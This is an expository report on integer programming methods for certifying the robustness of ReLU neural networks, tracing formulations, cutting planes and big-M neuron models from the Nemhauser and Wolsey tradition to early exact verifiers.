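# Integer programming techniques in neural network verification: the Nemhauser and Wolsey tradition and certified robustness

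## What a robustness verifier must prove, and the vocabulary of integer programming

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, not only on those someone has tested. A central property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the class the network assigns to it. A proof of this for one input is called a robustness certificate. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the interest in such proofs to the mid-2010s, when researchers found that image classifiers are unusually easy to fool. Its example is a photograph of a Siberian husky that the classifier MobileNetV2 labels a wallaby after a small, targeted change to the pixels. Such an attack can disprove robustness, but failing to find one does not prove it. *Evaluating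 Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points to several defences that looked successful when published but that new attacks later defeated.

For networks built from piecewise linear functions, the search for a proof is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must take integer values. Operations researchers have studied such problems for more than half a century, and George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey's 1988 textbook, *Integer and Combinatorial Optimization*, is a standard account of what they learned.

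### The margin problem

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network the activation is ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. With $L$ layers, weight matrices $W^l$ and bias vectors $b^l$, the network computes

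$$h^0 = x,\qquad h^l = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^l h^{l-1} + b^l)\ \text{ for } l = 1,\dots,L-1,\qquad f(x) = W^L h^{L-1} + b^L.$$

The input to the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer has no ReLU and yields one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Many classifiers then convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but a verifier can drop it because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

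The perturbation set is the set of all inputs that count as small changes of a given input $\hat{x}$. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual choice lets every pixel move by at most ε:

$$\mathcal{G} = \{x : |x_j - \hat{x}_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ 0 \le x_j \le 1 \ \text{for every pixel } j\}.$$

This is a box, described by a few linear inequalities per pixel. It corresponds to measuring change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change in any one coordinate.

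Suppose the correct class of $\hat{x}$ is $i$, and pick some wrong class $k$. The margin problem asks how far the score of $k$ can rise above that of $i$:

$$m_k = \max_{x \in \mathcal{G}}\; f_k(x) - f_i(x).$$

If $m_k$ is negative for every wrong class, the network is robust at $\hat{x}$. Ten classes give nine margin problems, which Tjeng and colleagues combine into one by putting a maximum over the wrong classes inside the model. A value of exactly zero is a tie, so the verdict depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

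A verifier needs only the sign of $m_k$, not its exact value. Any point of $\mathcal{G}$ with a positive margin is a counterexample, an input close to $\hat{x}$ that the network misclassifies, even if it is far from the worst case. A dual bound, which is a proven upper limit on the margin, is a certificate once it falls below zero. A dual bound of −0.3 completes the proof when the true optimum is −1.2, but a bound of +0.4 on a true optimum of −0.1 is inconclusive, even though it is closer to the optimum. The solver therefore raises the best margin it has found and lowers the bound it has proved, and stops once the first is positive or the second negative. Gradient attacks supply only the first of these numbers. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) note in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that rigorous dual bounds can guarantee robustness in a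 way that purely primal methods, which only look for good feasible points, cannot.

### Relaxation, and branch and bound

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. If we fix which neurons are active, each ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero, so the network becomes a single linear map and the margin problem becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The difficulty is the number of linear pieces, which can grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues construct a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer whose output has $4^L$ linear pieces after $L$ layers, so ten layers, with forty neurons in all, give more than a million pieces.

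Mixed-integer programming can represent a network without listing its linear pieces. It gives each neuron whose state is in doubt a binary variable, 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and uses linear constraints to tie that variable to the neuron's behaviour. These are usually big-M constraints, which the binary variable switches on or off with the help of a large constant. The solver then searches over the binary variables, and how well it searches depends on the information it gets from the LP relaxation, which is the same program without the integrality requirement.

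The relaxation allows every point of the original problem and usually many more. For a maximisation problem, its optimum is therefore a dual bound, at least as high as the true optimum. If the relaxation of a margin problem has a negative optimum, solving that one linear program completes the certificate. Otherwise, the relaxed solution is often useless, and rounding does not fix it. Bilkent University's *Solving Integer Programming Models with Branch-and-Bound* (2021) gives a two-variable problem whose relaxation has its optimum at (3/2, 2), with value 2. Rounding gives (1, 2) or (2, 2), both of which violate a constraint, and the best integer points have value 1.

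Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem. An example from SMU's *Branch-and-Bound Example 2* is small enough to follow by hand:

$$\max\ 5x_1 + 8x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 + x_2 \le 6,\quad 5x_1 + 9x_2 \le 45,\quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0 \text{ and integer}.$$

The relaxation has its optimum at (2.25, 3.75) with value 41.25. No integer lies between 2 and 3, so every integer solution satisfies either $x_1 \le 2$ or $x_1 \ge 3$. The solver creates one subproblem for each case, solves the relaxation of each, and carries on splitting where it must. It closes a subproblem for good when the relaxation is infeasible, when its solution happens to be integer, or when its value is no better than that of an integer point already in hand. The complete search takes nine linear programs:

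| LP | Added constraints | Optimum of the relaxation | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (2.25, 3.75) | 41.25 | split on x₁ |
| 2 | x₁ ≥ 3 | (3, 3) | 39 | integer, best so far |
| 3 | x₁ ≤ 2 | (2, 3.89) | 41.11 | split on x₂ |
| 4 | x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 3 | (2, 3) | 34 | worse than 39, close |
| 5 | x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≥ 4 | (1.8, 4) | 41 | split on x₁ |
| 6 | x₁ = 2, x₂ ≥ 4 | none | – | infeasible, close |
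| 7 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 4 | (1, 4.44) | 40.56 | split on x₂ |
| 8 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ = 4 | (1, 4) | 37 | worse than 39, close |
| 9 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 5 | (0, 5) | 40 | integer, optimal |

The order of splitting affects how many linear programs the search must solve. In *Integer Programming Example (Branch and Bound)*, jlaura splits the same problem on $x_2$ first, and the search needs seven linear programs instead of nine.

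The table also shows how a verifier can save work by checking only the sign of the optimum. The first linear program is enough to show that the objective cannot reach 42, because it gives an upper bound of 41.25. Showing that it can reach 39 takes two linear programs, since the second produces the point (3, 3). Ruling out 40.5, just above the true optimum, takes all nine. Margin problems behave the same way, with zero as the threshold. Verification tends to take more computation when an input is barely robust or barely non-robust than when its worst-case margin is far from zero on either side. Each split in the verifier's tree fixes one neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other.

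### Strong and weak formulations

Replacing the constraint $5x_1 + 9x_2 \le 45$ with $2x_1 + 3x_2 \le 15$ improves the formulation while keeping the same 25 integer points and the same number of constraints. The relaxation now has corners at (0, 0), (0, 5), (3, 3) and (6, 0). All four are integer and the best is (0, 5), with value 40, so the solver finishes after one linear program. Both versions model the problem correctly and differ only in the fractional points they allow, which is where the solver spends its time.

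Most of the vocabulary of formulation strength describes this difference. The target is the convex hull of the feasible points, the smallest convex set that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

A valid inequality, or cut, is an inequality that every integer-feasible point satisfies. Both $5x_1 + 9x_2 \le 45$ and $2x_1 + 3x_2 \le 15$ are valid here.

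A valid inequality is facet-defining if a minimal description of the convex hull must include it. The boundary of such an inequality runs along a full side of the hull, while that of a weaker one touches the hull at a corner or not at all. Anderson and colleagues require that the points of the hull satisfying the inequality with equality span a set exactly one dimension lower than the hull. The line $2x_1 + 3x_2 = 15$ runs along the edge from (0, 5) to (3, 3), so its inequality is facet-defining. The line $5x_1 + 9x_2 = 45$ meets the hull only at (0, 5), so its inequality is not facet-defining.

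Separation is the task of finding an inequality in a given family that a given point violates, or showing that the family contains no such inequality. For example, $2x_1 + 3x_2 \le 15$ separates the fractional point (2.25, 3.75), where the left-hand side equals 15.75.

The remaining terms describe whole formulations, which may contain variables that the modelled set does not have. A formulation is sharp if its LP relaxation, projected to the original variables, is exactly the convex hull of the modelled set. It is ideal if the binary variables take integer values at every corner of the relaxation. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but the converse is false. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (Vielma, 2015) gives a counterexample using a piecewise linear function on the interval from 0 to 3, with values 2, 3, 1 and 1 at the whole numbers. The textbook model describes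 this function with weights on the four breakpoints and three binary variables that select a segment. The model is sharp, so minimising over its relaxation gives the correct minimum of 1. But one optimal corner has $x = 2.5$ and two of the segment variables equal to one half. This point is a true minimiser, but a general-purpose solver cannot detect this, so it must branch or try a rounding heuristic.

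An extended formulation uses extra continuous variables to gain strength. A polyhedron with few faces can have a projection with many, so an exact description can be much shorter in the larger space than in the original one. The survey *Extended formulations in combinatorial optimization* notes that exact descriptions in the original variables often need exponentially many inequalities, and it focuses on cases where adding a polynomial number of variables reduces the number of inequalities to a polynomial.

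A weak relaxation can make verifying a network much slower. Tjeng and colleagues verified a classifier of handwritten digits against changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, and they computed the lower and upper limits on each pre-activation in two ways. The standard version used only the small box around each image. The comparison version used the whole range of valid images and added the small box afterwards. Both versions describe the same perturbed images and network outputs, but the mean solve time was 0.08 seconds in the standard version and 56.47 seconds in the comparison, and the mean number of nodes in the search tree rose from 1.91 to about 650. Computing the tighter limits took 3.44 seconds per image, against 1.49 for the looser ones (excluding a one-off hour of preparation), but the extra time was small compared with the solve time saved. The saving comes partly from the tighter relaxation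 and partly from the fact that narrower limits prove more neurons to be always active or always inactive over the box, and these stable neurons need no binary variable.

A formulation's size matters as well as its strength. Vielma stresses that a model can be too large to solve, since the solver must solve a linear program of the model's full size at every node of the tree. He finds a high correlation between favourable formulation properties and good performance, but warns that it is hard to predict accurately which of two formulations a modern solver will handle faster. The terms "sharp" and "ideal" describe a formulation of one chosen piece of the problem, which in a network is usually a single neuron. Combining ideal formulations of all the neurons does not generally give an ideal formulation of the network. A sharp formulation of the whole network would turn the margin problem into one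 linear program, but Vielma observes that building such a formulation for an entire problem is normally harder than solving the problem.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that stops at a relaxation is incomplete. It checks a set that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set, along with some it cannot produce. If this larger set contains no misclassification, the certificate is sound. If it does contain one, the verifier cannot determine whether the misclassification is real or an artefact of the relaxation, so some robust inputs stay unproved. A complete verifier checks the exact set of outputs and, given enough time, returns either a certificate or a counterexample for every input. Branch and bound over the binary variables is complete in this sense. As Tjeng and colleagues remark, a complete verifier that runs out of time has also resolved only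 a fraction of its queries, though its user can raise that fraction by waiting longer.

Completeness is expensive because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard: a method that solved every instance in polynomial time would do the same for thousands of combinatorial problems for which nobody has found one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list, each made of three variables or their negations, contains at least one true entry. Each variable becomes a network input with values 0 and 1, and a negation is $1 - x$. For a clause with entries $t_1, t_2, t_3$, one ReLU suffices:

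$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t_1 - t_2 - t_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The output neuron adds up the clauses. It can reach the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies them all, so anyone who can decide which outputs the network reaches can decide 3-SAT.

The difficult step is handling network inputs that range over a continuous interval rather than {0, 1}. Katz and colleagues add a gadget for each input, $\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this constraint also allows $x = 1/2$, where the expression is 0. An easy repair is to require $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1/2)$ to equal 0. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, this function rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0, so only the two endpoints satisfy the constraint.

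Later papers extend the hardness result. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several forms of the robustness question, with perturbations measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, are co-NP-complete. A counterexample to robustness is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but a certificate of robustness need not have a short form unless NP and co-NP coincide, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes an entire truth assignment in the base-4 digits of a single number, so that a version of the problem with one input, restricted to numbers whose digits are 1 and 3, is already NP-hard. These hardness results depend on the network's nonlinearity. If every neuron simply outputs its weighted sum, the question reduces to a linear program, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

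NP-hardness concerns the worst case, in which a solver might have to examine up to $2^n$ activation patterns for $n$ neurons. Actual instances can be far easier. In the standard version of Tjeng and colleagues' experiment, the median number of nodes was zero, so at least half of the images needed no search. However, that classifier had been trained to be robust, and an ordinary network would be harder to verify.

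### The Nemhauser and Wolsey tradition

"The Nemhauser and Wolsey tradition" is this report's shorthand for the following approach, not an established name that verification researchers use for a school. One judges a formulation first by how closely its LP relaxation fits the convex hull, and only then by its number of variables or constraints. One then strengthens it with valid inequalities derived from the structure of the problem, preferably facet-defining ones. If a family of inequalities is too large to write down, one leaves it out at the start and adds only the members that the current LP solution violates.

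The two-variable problem shows the whole cycle. Solving the original relaxation gives (2.25, 3.75). Separation shows that this point violates $2x_1 + 3x_2 \le 15$, so we add that inequality and solve again. The second linear program returns (0, 5), which is optimal for the integer problem. This method solves two linear programs instead of nine, but it requires knowing where to look for the cut.

The two names are a fair but incomplete label for the method. The prize citations on *George L. Nemhauser*, a page from INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research, credit the pair with pioneering polyhedral combinatorics, the study of such convex hulls, before cutting planes were fashionable or successful in practice. The committee that gave their textbook the Lanchester Prize in 1989 reported a widespread belief that they had "defined the way people will think about and discuss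 the field". Nemhauser also wrote MINTO with Savelsbergh and Sigismondi, a precursor of today's branch-and-cut codes, which add cuts during the tree search. Others supplied much of the rest. Vielma credits the term "sharp" to Jeroslow and Lowe and "locally ideal" to Padberg and Rijal. Disjunctive programming, the theory of optimising over a union of polyhedra, is chiefly the work of Egon Balas.

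## On/off constraints in integer programming before neural networks, to 2016

A ReLU neuron switches between two behaviours, and operations researchers were modelling such switches decades before anyone verified a neural network. For example, a factory is open or closed, or a machine is running or idle, and some constraint applies in only one of the two cases. Most of the formulations and cuts that verifiers later used come from this work.

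### The fixed charge and its constant

Suppose a factory pays a set-up cost $k$ if it produces anything at all, plus $c$ for each unit. Let $x$ be the quantity produced and let the binary variable $z$ be 1 if the factory is set up. The cost is then $kz + cx$, and one constraint ties the two variables together:

$$x \le u z.$$

The factory produces nothing when $z = 0$ and up to $u$ units when $z = 1$. This is the simplest big-M constraint, with $u$ as the large constant. The modelling guide *Integer Linear Programming Tricks* requires only a "sufficiently large upper bound" on $x$. Every such $u$ allows the same integer solutions, but the LP relaxation gets weaker as $u$ grows.

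Take a set-up cost of 500 and an order for 20 units, and ignore the cost per unit. The true cost is 500. The relaxation allows fractional values of $z$, so it picks the smallest one that satisfies the constraint, $z = 20/u$:

| u | z in the relaxation | Cost in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 |

The best choice of $u$ is the largest value $x$ can take in any solution worth considering. That value is clearly 20 here, but finding it in a large model is itself an optimisation problem.

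Merging several on/off constraints into one also weakens the relaxation. Balas (2005), in *Projection, Lifting and Extended Formulation in Integer and Combinatorial Optimization*, compares two models for deciding which plants to open. Suppose plant A can serve customers 1, 2 and 3, and plant B can serve customers 3, 4 and 5. Both must open, because only A can serve customer 1 and only B can serve customer 5. A compact model has one constraint per plant, which caps the number of customers served at $3z$. Its relaxation covers all five customers with 5/3 of a plant. A longer model has one constraint for each pair of plant and customer, which caps the share of the customer's demand met by the plant at $z$. Its relaxation opens both plants fully. Balas shows that the compact model is also weaker in general by eliminating the service variables and comparing what remains.

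### Choosing among several polyhedra

Many on/off conditions require a point $x$ to lie in at least one of $k$ polyhedra, $P_i = \{x : A_i x \le b_i\}$. The big-M model has a binary variable $z_i$ for each polyhedron, with $\sum_i z_i = 1$, and relaxes the constraints of $P_i$ when $z_i = 0$. The smallest valid constant for a constraint is the largest value of its left-hand side over the other polyhedra.

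Vielma shows how much the constants can matter, using a set of $n$ line segments, one on each coordinate axis, running from −1 to 1. If every constant equals 1, the relaxation contains points whose coordinates add up to $n-1$, although the sum never exceeds 1 on the convex hull. The smallest valid constants reduce the model to $-z_i \le x_i \le z_i$ for each $i$, which is ideal. This model has only $2n$ inequalities besides the conditions on $z$, while a description of the same hull without the binary variables needs $2^n$.

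Even the smallest constants can leave a gap. Another of Vielma's examples has two tent-shaped polyhedra over the same floor, $x_3 \ge 0$:

$$P_1:\ |x_1| + x_3 \le 1,\ |x_2| + x_3 \le 2, \qquad P_2:\ |x_1| + x_3 \le 2,\ |x_2| + x_3 \le 1.$$

Both tents have height 1. The tightest big-M model requires $|x_1| + x_3 \le z_1 + 2z_2$ and $|x_2| + x_3 \le 2z_1 + z_2$. When $z_1 = z_2 = 1/2$, both right-hand sides equal 3/2, so the relaxation contains a point at height 1.5 and the model is not sharp. Blair proved that deciding whether such a model is sharp is NP-hard, even if the polyhedra differ only in their right-hand sides.

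Egon Balas found a formulation without this defect. It gives every polyhedron its own copy $x^i$ of the variables and scales the polyhedron by its binary variable:

$$A_i x^i \le b_i z_i \ \text{ for all } i,\qquad x = \sum_{i=1}^k x^i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^k z_i = 1,\qquad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Balas's theorem states that, for bounded non-empty polyhedra, the relaxation projects exactly onto the convex hull of their union. The model is also ideal. To see why the projection is exact, take any point of the relaxation. If $z_i$ is positive, dividing $x^i$ by $z_i$ gives a point of $P_i$. If $z_i$ is zero, then $A_i x^i \le 0$, and since $P_i$ is bounded, $x^i$ must be zero. So

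$$x = \sum_{i:\,z_i>0} z_i \left(\frac{x^i}{z_i}\right)$$

is a weighted average of points from the polyhedra, which places it in the convex hull. In the tent example, the two copies of the height satisfy $x_3^1 \le z_1$ and $x_3^2 \le z_2$, so the total height cannot exceed 1.

According to Sawaya and Grossmann, Balas developed the theory in a widely cited research report in the mid-1970s, which appeared as a journal paper only in 1998. The theorem can produce large formulations because $k$ polyhedra in $n$ dimensions need $kn$ copied variables. Vielma describes two simplices, the $n$-dimensional analogues of triangles, whose union has a convex hull with $2^{n+1}$ facets. He proves that no sharp formulation of polynomial size exists for this union if the number of added continuous variables stays fixed as $n$ grows. Faenza, Di Summa and Conforti (2019), in *Balas formulation for the union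 of polytopes is optimal*, later confirmed that the size of Balas's formulation for two polytopes is the best possible in general. Huchette and Vielma (2018), in *A geometric way to build strong mixed-integer programming formulations*, warn that ideal extended formulations can perform worse than expected despite their strength.

A solver can use the theorem without keeping the copies throughout the search. Given a point $\hat{x}$ from a weaker relaxation, it can solve a separate linear program to check whether suitable copies exist. If none do, linear programming duality gives an inequality that $\hat{x}$ violates and every point of the union satisfies. When the union comes from setting a binary variable to 0 or 1, this inequality is called a lift-and-project cut. Balas also describes how to avoid solving the larger linear program by using a sequence of pivots in the original one.

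### Which sets a mixed-integer program can represent

Robert Jeroslow and James Lowe proved that a set can be modelled with linear constraints, continuous variables and binary variables exactly when it is a finite union of polyhedra with the same recession cone. The recession cone consists of the directions in which one can travel forever without leaving the polyhedron. For a non-empty bounded polyhedron, it contains only the zero vector.

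The first half of the proof uses the fact that there are finitely many ways to fix all the binary variables, each of which leaves a polyhedron. The non-empty polyhedra differ only in their right-hand sides, so they share a recession cone. The other half follows from Balas's formulation, which remains valid for unbounded polyhedra as long as they have the same recession cone.

Without an upper limit on production, the set of allowed costs in the fixed-charge model is a vertical ray at $x = 0$ joined to an unbounded region starting at height $k$. Production can grow forever in the region but not on the ray, so the two parts have different cones, and no choice of binary variables can model the set. The bound $u$ is therefore necessary as well as convenient. General integer variables, which may take any whole-number value, can represent more sets. Vielma's example is zero together with all integers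 from 2 upwards, which is the set of values of $2y_1 + 3y_2$ for non-negative integers $y_1$ and $y_2$. But even general integer variables cannot model the fixed charge without a bound.

The theorem implies that binary variables can model the graph of a continuous function on a bounded domain if and only if the function is piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces, each defined on a polytope. The ReLU is such a function, and its graph is a union of two polytopes when the neuron's inputs range over a box.

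### Piecewise linear functions

Applying Balas's formulation to the pieces of a piecewise linear function gives the multiple-choice model. Suppose the function is $m_i x + c_i$ on the interval from $d_{i-1}$ to $d_i$, for $i = 1,\dots,k$. The model selects one piece and places the input in that piece's copy:

$$t = \sum_{i=1}^k (m_i x^i + c_i z_i),\qquad x = \sum_{i=1}^k x^i,\qquad d_{i-1} z_i \le x^i \le d_i z_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^k z_i = 1,$$

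where $t$ is the function value and every $z_i$ is binary. The textbook model from the previous section, with weights on the breakpoints, is sharp but not ideal. The multiple-choice model is ideal, a property it inherits from Balas's formulation.

Both models need a binary variable for every piece. In 2011, Vielma and Nemhauser, in *Modeling Disjunctive Constraints with a Logarithmic Number of Binary Variables and Constraints*, reduced this to about $\log_2 k$ by giving each piece a binary code. Take four intervals with breakpoints 0 to 4, and write the input as a weighted average of the breakpoints with weights $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_4$. Only the two weights at the ends of the chosen interval may be positive. Code the intervals 00, 01, 11 and 10, so that neighbours differ in one digit, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the digits of the chosen code. Four inequalities then suffice:

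$$\lambda_3 + \lambda_4 \le w_1,\quad \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \le 1 - w_1,\quad \lambda_2 \le w_2,\quad \lambda_0 + \lambda_4 \le 1 - w_2.$$

For example, the code 01 forces $\lambda_3$, $\lambda_4$ and $\lambda_0$ to zero and leaves only the ends of the interval from 1 to 2. The savings grow quickly with the number of pieces. For a function of one variable with 1,024 pieces, the three models compare as follows:

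| Model | Binary variables | Inequalities linking them to the rest | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on breakpoints | 1,024 | 1,025 | sharp |
| Multiple-choice | 1,024 | 2,048 | ideal |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 20 | ideal |

Huchette and Vielma (2016) extended the logarithmic approach to obstacle avoidance, products of variables and piecewise linear functions of several variables. A ReLU has only two pieces, so it needs one binary variable with or without this approach.

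The choice of binary variables also affects branching. With one variable per piece, setting $z_i = 1$ selects piece $i$, but setting $z_i = 0$ rules out only that piece. We can instead define $w_i = z_i + z_{i+1} + \dots + z_k$, so that $w_i = 1$ means the chosen piece is number $i$ or later and $w_i = 0$ means it is earlier. Vielma compares the two on the simple task of finding the number closest to zero in an ordered list that is half negative and half positive. For a list of 100 numbers, plain branch and bound must branch on at least 50 of the original variables, but on only one of the new ones.

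### Mixed-integer rounding

The constructions so far strengthen a model before the solver starts. Cuts can strengthen one that the user has already written. One of the most useful comes from a single constraint with an integer variable $y$ and a continuous variable $s$:

$$y + s \ge 2.5,\qquad y \text{ integer},\qquad s \ge 0.$$

The relaxation has a corner at $y = 2.5$, $s = 0$. To cut it off, consider the two possibilities for $y$. If $y \ge 3$, then $0.5(3 - y)$ is at most zero, so $s$ is at least as large. If $y \le 2$, then

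$$s \ge 2.5 - y = 0.5 + (2 - y) \ge 0.5 + 0.5(2 - y) = 0.5(3 - y).$$

Either way,

$$s \ge 0.5(3 - y).$$

This is the mixed-integer rounding inequality, or MIR. At the fractional corner it requires $s \ge 0.25$, so it removes that corner. Its boundary, the line through (2, 0.5) and (3, 0), gives the edge of the convex hull that the relaxation lacked. For a general right-hand side $b$ with fractional part $f > 0$, the same argument gives $s \ge f(\lceil b \rceil - y)$, where $\lceil b \rceil$ is $b$ rounded up.

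Suppose a company must deliver 25 tonnes. It can hire 10-tonne trucks for 100 each, or pay another carrier 12 per tonne. With $y$ trucks and $s$ tonnes sent by the other carrier, the constraint is $10y + s \ge 25$. In the relaxation, the company hires 2.5 trucks at a cost of 250. Dividing the constraint by 10 and applying MIR gives $s \ge 5(3 - y)$, which raises the bound to 260. This equals the optimal cost, reached with two trucks and five tonnes sent by the other carrier.

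To apply MIR to a constraint with many variables, a solver first combines suitable continuous terms into a single $s$ and rounds the coefficients of the integer variables. It can also add several constraints together beforehand, and choosing which ones is much of the practical difficulty.

### Flow covers

In 1985 Manfred Padberg, Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey published a family of cuts for fixed-charge constraints that share a limited resource. Suppose several pipes feed a tank that can accept at most $b$ units. Pipe $j$ carries $x_j$ units, with $0 \le x_j \le u_j z_j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the pipe is open. A flow cover is a set $C$ of pipes whose total capacity exceeds $b$ by some amount $\lambda > 0$. The corresponding flow cover inequality is

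$$\sum_{j \in C} x_j + \sum_{j \in C} \max(0,\, u_j - \lambda)(1 - z_j) \le b.$$

Take two pipes with capacities 6 and 8 and a tank that accepts 10 units. The total capacity is 14, so $\lambda = 4$, and the inequality is

$$x_1 + x_2 + 2(1 - z_1) + 4(1 - z_2) \le 10.$$

To derive it, count the capacity that goes unused. The pipes could carry 14 units but the tank accepts only 10, so the capacity of the closed pipes plus the spare room in the open ones must be at least 4:

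$$6(1 - z_1) + 8(1 - z_2) + (6z_1 + 8z_2 - x_1 - x_2) \ge 4.$$

Closing either pipe already provides the required 4, so we can reduce the coefficients 6 and 8 in the first two terms to 4 without excluding any integer solution. Rearranging gives the flow cover inequality. It removes fractional points such as $x = (6, 4)$ with $z = (1, 0.5)$, where the left-hand side is 12. For these flows, the inequality forces the second pipe to be fully open.

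### Submodular functions

A set function assigns a number to every subset of a collection. It is submodular if adding an item to a set never increases the function's value by more than adding the same item to any subset of that set. Shared costs are often submodular. Suppose setting up for product 1 costs 3, setting up for product 2 costs 2, and setting up for both costs 4 because they share a machine. Product 2 adds 2 to the cost on its own but only 1 if the machine is already set up for product 1.

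With a binary variable $z_j$ for each item, such a function is defined only at points whose coordinates are 0 or 1. Relaxing the binary variables requires the function's convex envelope, the largest convex function on the cube that does not exceed the given values at the corners. Computing an envelope can be hard, but Jack Edmonds's work of 1970 provides a greedy method for submodular functions, and in 1983 László Lovász characterised the functions for which it works. The method sorts the items by decreasing $z_j$, adds them to the set in that order, and multiplies the increase in cost at each step by the $z_j$ of the item just added.

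At $z = (0.8, 0.5)$, product 1 comes first. It adds 3 and product 2 adds 1, so the envelope equals $0.8 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.9$. We can check this by writing the point as a weighted average of the corners, with weight $p$ on "both products", $0.8 - p$ on "product 1 only", $0.5 - p$ on "product 2 only", and the rest on "neither". The average cost is $3.4 - p$, and $p$ can range from 0.3 to 0.5, so the minimum is 2.9. Because the cost is submodular, the average is lowest when the larger set gets as much weight as possible. If producing both cost 6 instead of 4, the average would be $3.4 + p$ and its minimum 3.7, but the sorting rule would give 3.9, which is too high.

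Each order of the items gives one linear function. In the example these are $3z_1 + z_2$ and $2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the envelope is the larger of the two at every point. Ten items have more than 3.6 million orders, too many to write out in a model. But sorting the current values of $z$ identifies the most violated inequality, so a solver can add these inequalities only as it needs them. Researchers later used the same structure in relaxations of a single neuron.

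### Textbook knowledge and solver practice by 2016

Nemhauser and Wolsey's 1988 book covers mixed-integer rounding, valid inequalities for fixed-charge flows, and submodular optimisation. It was also a standard reference for lifting, which extends an inequality to variables it does not include. If an inequality is valid when some variables are fixed at zero, sequential lifting computes the strongest valid coefficient for each of those variables in turn. Balas refers readers to the book for this procedure and notes that, under certain conditions, lifting turns a facet of the restricted problem into a facet of the full one.

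Vielma's 2015 survey concentrates on formulations and indicates how established each was. He calls the model with weights on breakpoints a textbook formulation, the multiple-choice model standard, and logarithmic formulations an advanced technique that had recently attracted attention. For choices among polyhedra, he reports that traditional big-M models had been significantly more popular than an alternative by Balas, Blair and Jeroslow. Both avoid copied variables, but the alternative requires the polyhedra to have a common constraint matrix. In his MIT course guide, *IP Reference guide for integer programming formulations*, James Orlin usually gives the simplest way to turn a verbal condition into constraints, but he cautions that it is often not the best and that good formulations generally have relaxations with good bounds.

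Cutting planes were by then central to integer programming solvers. Vielma (2016), in *Advanced Mixed Integer Programming (MIP) Formulation Techniques*, uses the 49-city travelling salesman problem to explain why. The problem has about $10^{60}$ possible tours, yet four rounds of cuts solve it in less than a second on a phone. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson had used cuts to solve it by hand in 1954.

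When a user entered a plain big-M model, commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi generated MIR and flow cover cuts automatically, and could tighten some of the constants if the bounds on the variables allowed it. They would not normally rewrite the model with Balas's copied variables or detect a submodular function in the constraints, so users who wanted to exploit these had to build them into the model or write their own separation routines.

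## The first exact encodings of ReLU networks, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 several research groups wrote trained ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs and gave them to commercial solvers. The programs are nearly identical because every group treated a ReLU as an on/off constraint.

### The model of one neuron

Let $v$ be a neuron's pre-activation and $y = \max(0, v)$ its output, and suppose that $l \le v \le u$ on the perturbation set. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the neuron is stable and one linear equation describes it. If $l < 0 < u$, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ where the neuron is inactive and one from $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ where it is active.

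We can apply Balas's formulation to these two segments. Let $z = 1$ select the active segment, and give the segments their own copies $v^0$ and $v^1$ of the pre-activation:

$$l(1-z) \le v^0 \le 0,\qquad 0 \le v^1 \le uz,\qquad v = v^0 + v^1,\qquad y = v^1.$$

The two equations make the copies redundant, since $v^1 = y$ and $v^0 = v - y$. Substituting these leaves

$$y \ge v,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le v - l(1-z),\qquad y \le uz,\qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

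This is the big-M model of a ReLU, with $l$ and $u$ as its constants. If $z = 0$, the fourth inequality and $y \ge 0$ give $y = 0$, and $y \ge v$ then requires $v \le 0$. The third inequality becomes $y \le v - l$, which holds because $v \ge l$. If $z = 1$, the first and third inequalities give $y = v$, so $y \ge 0$ requires $v \ge 0$, and the fourth holds because $v \le u$. At $v = 0$, $z$ can take either value, and $y = 0$ in both cases.

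The substitution also preserves the strength of Balas's formulation, so the model is ideal for a single bounded $v$, as Anderson and colleagues state in their first proposition.

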